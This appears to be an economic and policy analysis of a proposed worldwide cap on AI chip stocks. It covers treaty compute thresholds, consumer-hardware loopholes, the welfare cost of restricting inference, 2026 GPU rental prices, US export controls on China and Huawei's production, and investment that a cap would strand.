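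The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s was chosen to fit its limits on training. The treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore do small experiments, but a banned run would be impractical.

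According to the notes to the draft, very few individuals own enough chips to reach the threshold, and nobody would reach it by accident with a pile of old game consoles. A business could exceed it with a single server. Eight H100s would fall below the threshold, but a server with eight B200s has about 20 H100-equivalents and would exceed it. Deloitte puts the price of an eight-chip server at $300,000 to $500,000 and expects companies to spend over $50 billion on their own AI hardware in 2026, which would buy about 125,000 such servers if they spent it on nothing else. The draft would allow governments to move small clusters into larger data centers while the owners kept using them remotely.

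These clusters would be hard to find. *If Anyone Builds It* expects the search to become quite hard below 100 chips, but suggests that inspectors might still have to lower the threshold to eight. The draft asks governments only to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so it does not require a register of every loose chip.

New desktop machines make that gap more important. Saad-Falcon and colleagues mention a Dell workstation with Nvidia's GB300 chip and 748 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold Kimi. Each workstation is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so six would stay under the threshold. A stock cap should count them, because they contain data-center chips.

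Gaming cards are harder to classify. An RTX 5090 has about 0.4 H100-equivalents of 8-bit capacity by Nvidia's specifications, so about 38 cards would reach the threshold. They would cost less than $100,000 at the 2025 price, a fifth of the price of 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards from their analysis but warn that such hardware will make any threshold harder to maintain. A treaty could exempt single cards but count large groups of them toward the cap.

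### Pooled devices as a loophole

Plan A would mainly regulate specialized AI chips and leave consumer hardware alone at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and argues that even the Chinese government could not enlist that many in secret.

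Communication is a large part of the difficulty. A model with a trillion weights produces about 2 terabytes of corrections at each training step, at 16 bits per correction. Sending them once over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take about nine days. Developers can compress the corrections and send them less often, but Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that run used data-center chips in different places rather than home devices.

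Generating practice attempts for a model to learn from needs much less communication, because each machine mostly sends back text. A group of gaming PCs could do this for any model small enough to fit on them. Pooled devices are therefore a more plausible loophole for improving small models than for training a frontier model from scratch.

A state with money could more easily buy gaming cards in bulk. About 240,000 RTX 5090s would provide 100,000 H100-equivalents for roughly $600 million at the 2025 price, and would draw about 140 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centers above 10 megawatts, so they would probably spot a single building that held all the cards. However, 140 sites of one megawatt each would look much like ordinary commercial buildings. Training across so many sites would be slow, but inspectors would still do better to watch bulk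 sales of gaming cards than to count phones.

The uncounted stock will also grow, and a binding cap could speed this up by making cloud AI expensive and powerful home computers more attractive. People already run agents on their own machines, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls this mostly ignored use "a sort of dark matter". Under Plan A, governments would step in if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, a level Astral Codex Ten expects it to reach in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. They would either limit production through tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI.

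Redesigned chips would keep the economic benefit of local inference while closing the loophole, but they may be hard to make, because inference is the first part of the training calculation. Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. That would make pooled devices less dangerous, but people who rely on local AI would be left with aging models and would send more of their requests back to the capped data centers.

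## Putting a price on the inference that a cap prevents

Home computers and more efficient software would soften the effect of a cap, but customers would still get less inference than they would without one. In the standard economic analysis of such a shortfall, the price rises until buyers want only the amount available. Buyers give up the uses that are worth little more to them than the old price. The remaining customers pay more, and the chips' owners receive the extra money as scarcity rent.

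Customers pay the rent, but someone else receives it, so the economy as a whole does not lose it. The net loss is the value of the uses that the cap prevents, minus what it would have cost to serve them.

### A worked example

Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on inference, every token costs the same to serve, and competition keeps the price equal to that cost. A cap then halves supply. If the elasticity of demand (ε) is 1, the price doubles, so customers still spend $200 billion but get half as much. Serving them costs $100 billion, which leaves $100 billion of rent. The lost uses were each worth between one and two times the old price. Together they were worth $139 billion and would have cost $100 billion to serve, so the net loss is about $39 billion.

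For other values of ε, with k as the share of supply that remains,

net loss ÷ original spending = (k^(1 − 1/ε) − 1) ÷ (1/ε − 1) − (1 − k).

When ε is exactly 1, the first term becomes −ln k.

| Supply removed | ε | New price ÷ old price | Net loss | Scarcity rent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1 | 1.1 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 10% | 0.5 | 1.2 | $2 billion | $42 billion |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | $39 billion | $100 billion |
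| 50% | 0.5 | 4 | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| 75% | 1 | 4 | $127 billion | $150 billion |
| 75% | 0.5 | 16 | $450 billion | $750 billion |

The net loss grows much faster than the cut. Removing a tenth of supply costs very little because only the least valuable uses disappear, but halving it costs about 40 times as much.

These figures are too low if the price already exceeds cost when the cap begins, as it probably does today. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, calculate that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run. Spreading the installation cost over five years gives a total of $1.1 million a year. Cloud companies' list prices for such a rack are $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. Large customers pay less than list prices, rents fall as chips age, and investors need a return,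 but these factors are unlikely to account for the whole difference. If the price were already twice the cost, halving supply would cause a net loss of $89 billion at an ε of 1, instead of $39 billion.

The example also assumes that higher prices decide who drops out. In 2026, several companies limited usage instead, which cuts off valuable uses along with trivial ones. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* suggests that AI tools may return 5 to 10 times what they cost. If the average use is worth five times its price, removing half of all use at random would destroy $500 billion of value and save $100 billion in costs, a net loss of $400 billion. A government that imposed a cap should therefore let prices rise.

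Governments could collect the rent by auctioning the right to hold chips. Otherwise it would go to the chips' owners, who are mostly American, and foreign customers would pay part of it. Owners would also have more reason to hide chips from regulators, because with supply halved and a demand elasticity (ε) of 0.5, a hidden chip that served customers would earn four times its normal income.

### How strongly users respond to price

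The best measurements of ε come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often run the same open model there at different prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 32,539 daily observations to estimate how much more customers buy from the cheaper companies. It finds an elasticity of 0.55 without adjusting for model quality, 1.08 after adjusting for it, and 1.11 in its preferred estimate, which also removes lasting differences between the companies. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by the blogger whoisnnamdi, also finds an elasticity of almost exactly one on OpenRouter.

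These figures overstate how much total use would fall under a cap. A customer can avoid one company's price increase by switching to another company, but a cap would raise prices everywhere. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends some requests to cheaper companies, which accounts for part of the measured response. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the short-run elasticity for the whole market is substantially below one.

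Comparing use across different models gives a far lower elasticity. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. That figure can't be used to estimate the effect of a cap, because it implies that halving supply would raise prices more than 10,000-fold. Better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which hides the effect of price.

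Customers can adjust more over several years, by redesigning their software to use fewer tokens or by moving to cheaper models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter went through closed models, which cost six times as much as open ones on average. Many customers could therefore switch to cheaper models, though part of that price gap is profit.

A cap would first remove the uses with the lowest value per chip-hour, and those could include expensive agents that try the same task many times. Demirer and colleagues report that translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, while customers doing search engine optimization (making web pages rank higher in search results) paid $1.40. Translation mostly runs on weaker models, which probably need little chip time per token, so its low price does not show that it would disappear first.

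An ε of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption for the first year of a cap, and 1 is reasonable after several years. A cap announced well in advance would therefore cost less than a sudden one. Suppose that a worldwide cap holds the stock at the end of 2027 to 50 million H100-equivalents, instead of the forecast 120 million, and that research and customers lose the same proportion of their computing power. If prices would equal costs without the cap, the net loss for every $100 billion that would have been spent on inference each year would be $29 billion at an ε of 1, or $82 billion at 0.5.

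### Rental prices in 2026

Many companies rent AI chips by the hour, so rental prices show how much a shortage raises the value of a chip. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as newer chips arrived. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from attention to the shortage, but other sources confirm the rise.

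The trading platform Ornn put the hourly rental price of an H100 at $3.28 by September, up 22% in a month (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, when an index of transactions stood at $2.74. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives November medians of $3.92 for renting on demand and $3.26 for reserving in advance. These figures measure different kinds of rental, so joining them into one series would exaggerate the increase.

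Each extra dollar in the hourly rental price adds $8,760 a year per H100-equivalent, or about $8.8 billion for a million of them, if they are rented all year. Owners with long contracts at old prices receive the increase only when those contracts end. The price rise cannot be used to infer ε, because both the supply of chips and the demand for them were growing.

### Benefits beyond the price

Businesses decide how much to pay for inference based on the profit they expect from it. The net loss therefore already includes many of their productivity gains, and adding those gains separately would count them twice. The net loss leaves out benefits that the buyer does not receive, such as a competitor's gains from copying a new way of working, and much of the value to people who use AI for free.

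Caoui (2025) used consumers' choices between pairs of chatbot answers to estimate how much they value chatbots. Consumer surplus, the value to users above what they pay, rose by $37 to $53 per user per month between 2024 and 2025. Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's gain to more intelligent models. A cap could therefore cost users more by slowing research than by limiting the supply of today's models.

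The effect on national productivity is harder to estimate. The St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) reports that 37% of American workers used generative AI in August 2025, but businesses take time to reorganize around a new technology. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes measurable productivity gains as the last stage, after better models and widespread adoption. Weak productivity data in the first year of a cap would therefore be a poor guide to its long-run cost.

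Exports are easier to bound. Carpinelli and colleagues put American exports of computer services at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 11% in a year. This includes ordinary cloud services and other digital work, so exports of AI inference were smaller. If foreign customers had no other suppliers, American companies could charge at least twice the price if they exported half as much, so the United States would lose no export revenue. If customers could switch to countries outside the agreement, the price elasticity of demand for American services might be 2. Halving the volume of all these exports would then reduce annual revenue from $82 billion to $58 billion. The loss to the United States would be smaller than the lost revenue, because American companies would also save the cost of providing those services.

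### AI investment and American growth

Many people judge the cost of limiting AI by how much AI investment contributes to economic growth. In the best-known estimate, the Harvard economist Jason Furman found that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, put the share at 50% for the year to the second quarter of 2026, using a broad definition of AI investment that includes data-center construction.

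Neither figure subtracts imports. Statisticians calculate gross domestic product (GDP) by adding up spending and then subtracting imports, because GDP measures only what a country produces. If an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million and GDP stays the same. A cap that prevents the purchase therefore doesn't lower GDP until the server would have started earning money.

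Carpinelli and colleagues found that, after subtracting imports, technology investment supplied only about 20% of American growth in the first nine months of 2025. The table adds figures for later quarters from Soto and colleagues, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), and from Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

| Quarter | Percentage points added to annualized growth, after imports | Source |
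|---|---:|---|
| 2025, first | 0.3 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025, second | 0.6 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025, third | 0.2 | Carpinelli and colleagues |
| 2025, fourth | 0.14 | Soto and colleagues |
| 2026, first | 0.73 | Soto and colleagues |
| 2026, third | about 0 | Econbrowser |

The definitions differ, but the average is about a third of a percentage point. The chief economist of Goldman Sachs called the contribution in 2025 "basically zero", according to Gizmodo.

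The correction for imports may be too large. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made in Taiwan, and Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the statistics may miss part of the profit that such companies earn at home. The table also leaves out what finished data centers produce. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that the services sold by new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as companies spend on building the centers. This calculation is optimistic because it uses list prices and assumes that the chips are always busy. Still, it suggests that a cap would eventually cost more through lost services than through lost construction.

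### Three published estimates

No one has published a direct estimate of what a cap on chip stocks would cost. The closest estimates are for a pause in AI development, a delay in building a data center and a tariff on chips.

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, modeled a two-year international pause starting in 2028. In the central case, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls 27.8%, or $20 trillion, and is still down 17.6% a year later. Lost AI revenue through 2040 has a present value of $112 trillion.

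Most of that revenue depends on extraordinary growth. McCluskey assumes that without a pause, annual GDP growth would reach 30% by 2040 and AI revenue would rise from $350 billion in 2025 to $200 trillion. McCluskey also assumes that progress after the pause runs at half the unrestricted rate. The two years of the pause account for less than 1% of the lost revenue before discounting, and a one-year pause reduces share prices almost as much as a four-year one. The estimate therefore mainly measures the effect of the regulation that follows the pause. The model also produces an "implied" loss of $840 trillion in the market value of AI companies, which is impossible to reconcile with its own $20 trillion fall in the index.

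McCluskey also assumes that companies cut spending on training by 90%, which makes chips cheaper for customers, whereas a stock cap would make them more expensive. Falls in share prices mostly reflect lower expected profits, so adding them to lost revenue would count much of the damage twice. McCluskey owns AI stocks, with about a third of his wealth in the memory maker Micron, but has donated to groups that work on AI policy and verification and expects to support a pause eventually.

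*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center $543 million, about 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less, at $441 million. Most of the cost of delay comes from receiving revenue later and from money tied up in an unfinished project.

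A 100-megawatt site with GB200 chips has roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents, so the delay costs about $4,500 for each. At that rate, delaying 10 million H100-equivalents by a year would cost their owners about $45 billion. But the model covers one data center at a time. If a cap delayed all of them, existing data centers could charge more, so part of the loss would become scarcity rent. A cap that permanently prevented a data center from being built would eliminate its whole lifetime value, which Carnegie estimates at about $10 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to host more of the world's AI infrastructure, call their conclusions "necessarily tentative".

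CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) estimates the effect of a 25% tariff on chips and servers. CCIA is a trade association of technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding the tariff. It assumes that equipment makes up 78% of data-center spending and that the United States imports 80% of it, so the tariff raises the cost of a data center by 15.6%. It then assumes how much of their planned construction different companies would cancel, delay past 2030 or move abroad:

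| Type of company | Share of planned construction | Assumed loss | Contribution to the total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large technology companies using their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Developers that rely on debt | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Others | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The lost construction totals 20% of the $2.25 trillion planned over five years, or $90 billion a year. CCIA treats each lost dollar of construction as a lost dollar of GDP and estimates a loss of 0.29% of GDP and 243,000 jobs.

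The percentages in the middle column are judgments, and the result depends almost entirely on them. The conversion from construction to GDP is also generous. CCIA estimates that only 65 cents of each dollar is American production, then multiplies by 1.7 to include spending by suppliers and workers. That multiplier is better suited to an economy where laid-off builders stay idle than to one where builders are scarce. Without it, the loss would be about $58 billion a year, or 0.19% of GDP. Some of that construction would also move abroad under a tariff, but a worldwide cap would prevent that move.

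### A one-time fall and a lasting loss

Phillips-Robins and colleagues put spending on computing clusters by the largest American technology companies at $670 billion in 2026, about 2% of American GDP. If a cap halved that spending, and 65% of the lost spending would have paid for American production, GDP would fall by about 0.7%. This would reduce growth only once, even if investment stayed at the lower level, and many of the displaced workers would find other jobs.

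Falling share prices could deepen the initial drop, because people spend less when their savings lose value. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) calculates that if household wealth had stayed flat in 2026, GDP growth would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. A stock market fall of roughly 7% in the second half of the year would have been enough to keep wealth flat. McCluskey predicts a fall four times as large. Central banks could offset part of the effect by cutting interest rates.

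Slower productivity growth does more damage because the losses accumulate. If a cap reduced growth by 0.1 percentage points a year for ten years, GDP would be about 1% lower in the tenth year. The losses over the decade would total about 5.5% of a year's GDP, or $1.7 trillion for an economy of $31.4 trillion. The 0.1 figure is only illustrative, but even a slowdown that small would cost more than losing half of AI construction for several years. If the cap ended and businesses caught up quickly, much of the annual loss would disappear.

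### Harms a slower rollout might avoid

AI construction competes with other projects for workers and money. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026 as data centers squeezed out home building. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) adds that businesses in several regions cannot find construction workers and that computer prices rose at a 13.1% annual rate. A cap would ease these pressures. But the worked example already subtracts the cost of the chips, power and labor that the lost inference would have used, so an estimate using the same method should not count the freed resources again.

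The example leaves out harms that neither AI companies nor their customers pay for. A slower rollout could give workers more time to find new jobs and governments more time to respond to accidents or misuse. It would also delay uses of AI that prevent harm, such as finding security flaws, so only the net change in harm counts.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of that difference, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to justify a cap. A cap with a net cost of $100 billion a year would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster (about a third of annual American GDP) by one percentage point. For a disaster ten times as large, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

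## What US export limits show about life under a chip ceiling

No country has lived under a negotiated cap on AI chips. The nearest real test is US export controls, which limit how many advanced chips other countries, above all China, can buy. Unlike a treaty, these controls apply to countries that had not agreed to them and leave the US stock unlimited. Smugglers have also supplied some of the restricted chips.

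China's experience under US export limits understates the cost of a worldwide cap in some ways and overstates it in others. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad and learn from models released by better-equipped American laboratories, both of which would be harder under a worldwide cap. But they also compete with rivals that face no limit, and China is spending heavily to replace foreign chips. A mutual cap would avoid much of that spending.

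### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to setting national ceilings in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, describes the rule's three tiers of countries.

| Tier | Examples | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Japan, Germany, Australia | None |
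| Most other countries | India, Malaysia, Poland | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, with exemptions |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Officials would normally refuse a license |

The rule set the middle tier's ceiling at 790 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16), so the ceiling came to about 50,000 H100s. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments could double their ceiling by aligning their export controls and security rules with those of the US.

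However, a country could hold far more than 50,000 H100-equivalents. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published by BIS, the US export-control agency, explains that officials would count exports from January 1, 2025, so chips already in a country did not use up its ceiling. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count either. Companies that passed a security review had separate limits. A local company could build up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and an American cloud company could place up to 7% of its worldwide capacity in any one middle-tier country. With a single approved local company, India could have added 370,000 H100-equivalents, more than seven times the 50,000 ceiling.

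A treaty could not copy these exemptions without weakening its security bound.

### A fixed ceiling and better chips

The rule capped total performance, so it would have allowed fewer chips as they improved. CSIS argues that this would have shrunk the ceiling, from 50,000 H100s to about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 GB300s, but the total capacity would have been the same. A cap on the number of chips would have loosened with every new generation of chips.

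A country at the ceiling would still have fallen behind the rest of the world. Fifty thousand H100-equivalents were about 0.75% of the world's stock at the start of 2025, but would be about 0.04% of the stock forecast for the end of 2027. Over the same three years, efficiency gains of threefold a year would let those chips do 27 times as many tasks of a given quality. Each year, the ceiling would have constrained a hospital that used AI to summarize records less, and a cloud company competing with American rivals more. A treaty that limited all the major countries would remove much of the effect on the cloud company.

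### Objections and withdrawal

CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. The country's data-center capacity was on course to reach about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, up from 0.1 in 2023, with nearly half of it suited to advanced AI chips. Fifty thousand H100-equivalents of GB200 hardware would need about 41 megawatts before cooling, or roughly 2% of the capacity suited to those chips. Approved companies could have used more of that capacity, but the American cloud company Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, would probably have exceeded the 7% limit there. An Oracle executive published a series of attacks on the rule.

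Other objections were about status. Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, were in the same tier as Yemen. CSIS warned that countries in the middle tier would resent being kept a generation behind and might develop their own chips or turn to Chinese open models.

CSIS also predicted that the Trump administration would probably keep the rule and expand it. Instead, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies would have had to start complying on May 15. The forecasts of economic harm therefore remain untested, and the episode is better evidence about whether states will accept such ceilings than about what the ceilings cost. In November 2026, BIS formally repealed most of the rule and began requiring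 licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted chips for American companies there.

### The limits on China

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States bars its best AI chips from China, and Nvidia designs slower versions |
| October 2023 | The United States bars those versions too, and Nvidia designs the H20 |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts H20 sales |
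| July 2025 | The administration reverses the halt |
| January 2026 | The administration begins to consider H200 sales case by case |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China, and Washington restricts Chinese use of data centers abroad |

The H200 decision was a large concession because one H200 has nearly seven times the H20's capacity. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

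Washington also limited how many chips each Chinese company could buy. Press reports put the limit at 75,000, while *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts it at up to 100,000 and says most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

Few companies came near either figure, because Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 chips. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong even though Chinese technology companies wanted them.

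That figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, which would be fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. Still, the American ceiling was clearly not the tighter limit for these buyers in 2026. Both governments' restrictions together caused China's chip shortage that year, so the shortage cannot be used to estimate the cost of the American restrictions alone.

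### Shortages, prices and rented chips

Chinese developers had run short of capacity before then. In February 2025, after its R1 model became popular worldwide, DeepSeek stopped selling credits to software developers for almost three weeks, citing a lack of servers. A sudden rush of users could have caused the shortage even without export controls, and American companies also imposed limits in 2026.

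Hardware prices show a more persistent shortage. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that one quoted price for a server with eight H200s in mainland China had roughly tripled in the year to late October. A university agreed to pay 437,350 yuan (about $60,000) each for two H200 cards, around twice the American price of an H100 in 2025. These are only one quote and one small purchase, but Chinese chips were also in short supply. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, postponed its exports.

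Despite China's shortage of chips, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 sells for less than a seventh of GPT-5.5's price per output token. That price is weak evidence about scarcity inside China, because anyone can download Kimi, and companies outside China can run it on chips that no export rule limits. Under a worldwide cap, those companies would be short of chips too.

Chinese companies also rented chips in other countries. CSIS cites a projection from early 2025 that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If all of it were used for H100 servers, it would support more than 400,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the estimated stock in China at the end of 2025, but some of it may be used for ordinary servers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that US rules did not limit such rentals as of May 2026, and that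 cloud companies did not publish how much compute Chinese customers used.

Chinese companies have also been able to use chips in data centers outside China, so a count of the chips on Chinese territory understates their computing power by an amount nobody outside the industry knows. The US government moved to restrict this access in November 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know that it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centers already above that level have 90 days to get a license.

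### Huawei's chips as a substitute

China has replaced some of the chips blocked by US export limits with its own. These Chinese chips already run popular models for customers and are starting to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

Replacing Western chips with Chinese ones is harder in training, partly because of software. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as needing technical scrutiny.

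The larger problem is quantity. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing capacity as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing capacity per gigabyte to grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives a roughly 100-fold gap in total computing capacity. The present gap is smaller, probably because Huawei has been using memory it imported earlier.

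In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI sites, Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images and calculated that the four AI buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. They then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales, allowing four months for installation. The three operating buildings held about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

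Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which would put Colossus 2 at over 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger also needs more electricity for the same work. If its buildings are similar in size, it has about 380 H100-equivalents per megawatt, less than a third of the figure for Nvidia's GB200 hardware.

Chips are scarcer in China than electricity and buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put China's total data-center capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. China thus has more than 40% as much data-center capacity as the United States but only about a seventh as much AI computing capacity. Building more data centers will not by itself close the gap in AI computing. The government has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centers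 with 80% domestic chips, but James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warns that limited chip production could delay it.

### Effects on customers and on research

Chinese consumers adopted AI in large numbers despite the limits. Everlyn and colleagues report that Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, has 345 million monthly users, about a quarter of the population. But chat needs little hardware. If each user received ten 1,000-token answers a day, Doubao would have to generate 40 million tokens a second. At the output estimated earlier for a GB200 rack running Kimi, that would take about 100 racks, or 18,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the same work took five times as much capacity on Chinese chips, the total would be under 5% of China's stock at the end of 2025.

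Chatbot use is therefore a poor test of whether a ceiling holds back adoption. Agents that work through long documents or programs can need 40 times as much capacity per output token as chatbots do, so a shortage would affect them much more. No public data show how much more Chinese businesses would use agents if they had more chips.

The limits had a smaller effect on research than the difference in chip stocks would suggest. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, but that the United States would keep a large advantage in total computing capacity and could use it to transform its economy. The prediction about models was slightly too optimistic, since the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the frontier in early 2026.

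One reason may be that some developers prioritized research over serving customers. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, spent far more on research than on serving customers. But both companies had small revenues, and ByteDance and Alibaba, which have many more customers, may have divided their chips differently. The gap in the size of the largest sites could matter more for research in future, because large training runs are easier on one site.

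CSIS cites DeepSeek as proof that scarcity leads to better optimization. The claim is plausible, but DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia's H800, a slightly restricted chip that China could buy legally until October 2023, so it was not working under today's limits. American companies also improved efficiency quickly while buying as many chips as they could get. It is unknown how much of the Chinese improvement would have happened anyway.

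Even large efficiency gains from scarcity would not make up for the missing chips. With about a seventh of the American stock, Chinese developers who got twice as much inference from each H100-equivalent and set aside the same share for customers could still serve less than a third as much from chips at home as American developers could. Scarcity probably made some adoption possible by spurring efficiency gains, but it probably prevented more, mainly in heavy business use.

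China's research record also understates how much a worldwide cap would slow AI research. Chinese developers could learn from the published methods of laboratories with far more chips, and train their own models on the outputs of those laboratories' models. Under a cap that limited every leading country, no developer would have an unrestricted competitor to learn from.

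## Counting the investment that a cap would strand

US export limits mostly stopped Chinese companies from buying chips they did not yet have. A worldwide cap would also affect companies that have already paid for chips, started buildings and agreed to buy power for decades. The amount of investment stranded would depend on what the companies have committed, how long each asset lasts and whether anyone else could use it.

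### Spending and promises

Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives a similar forecast. The more commonly quoted figure of about $800 billion covers only the American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud networks. It includes some spending unrelated to AI but leaves out private and foreign companies.

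Spending is still accelerating. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found growth of 70% a year at five hyperscalers since 2023. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four of them (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Analysts' forecasts in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* total about $4.6 trillion for 2027 to 2030. A cap imposed today could not strand most of that money, because companies have not yet spent or promised it and can still use it for something else.

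Companies disclose these promises in the footnotes to their accounts. A purchase commitment, which is a contract to buy something later, stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, and a lease stays off until it starts. The figures for Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Amazon are for the end of September and come from *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026). Those for Microsoft and Oracle come from an August report, 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026).

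| Company | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet started |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alphabet | $924 billion | $131 billion |
| Meta | $455 billion | $356 billion |
| Amazon | $254 billion | $165 billion |
| Microsoft | not published | $329 billion |
| Oracle | not in these sources | $260 billion |

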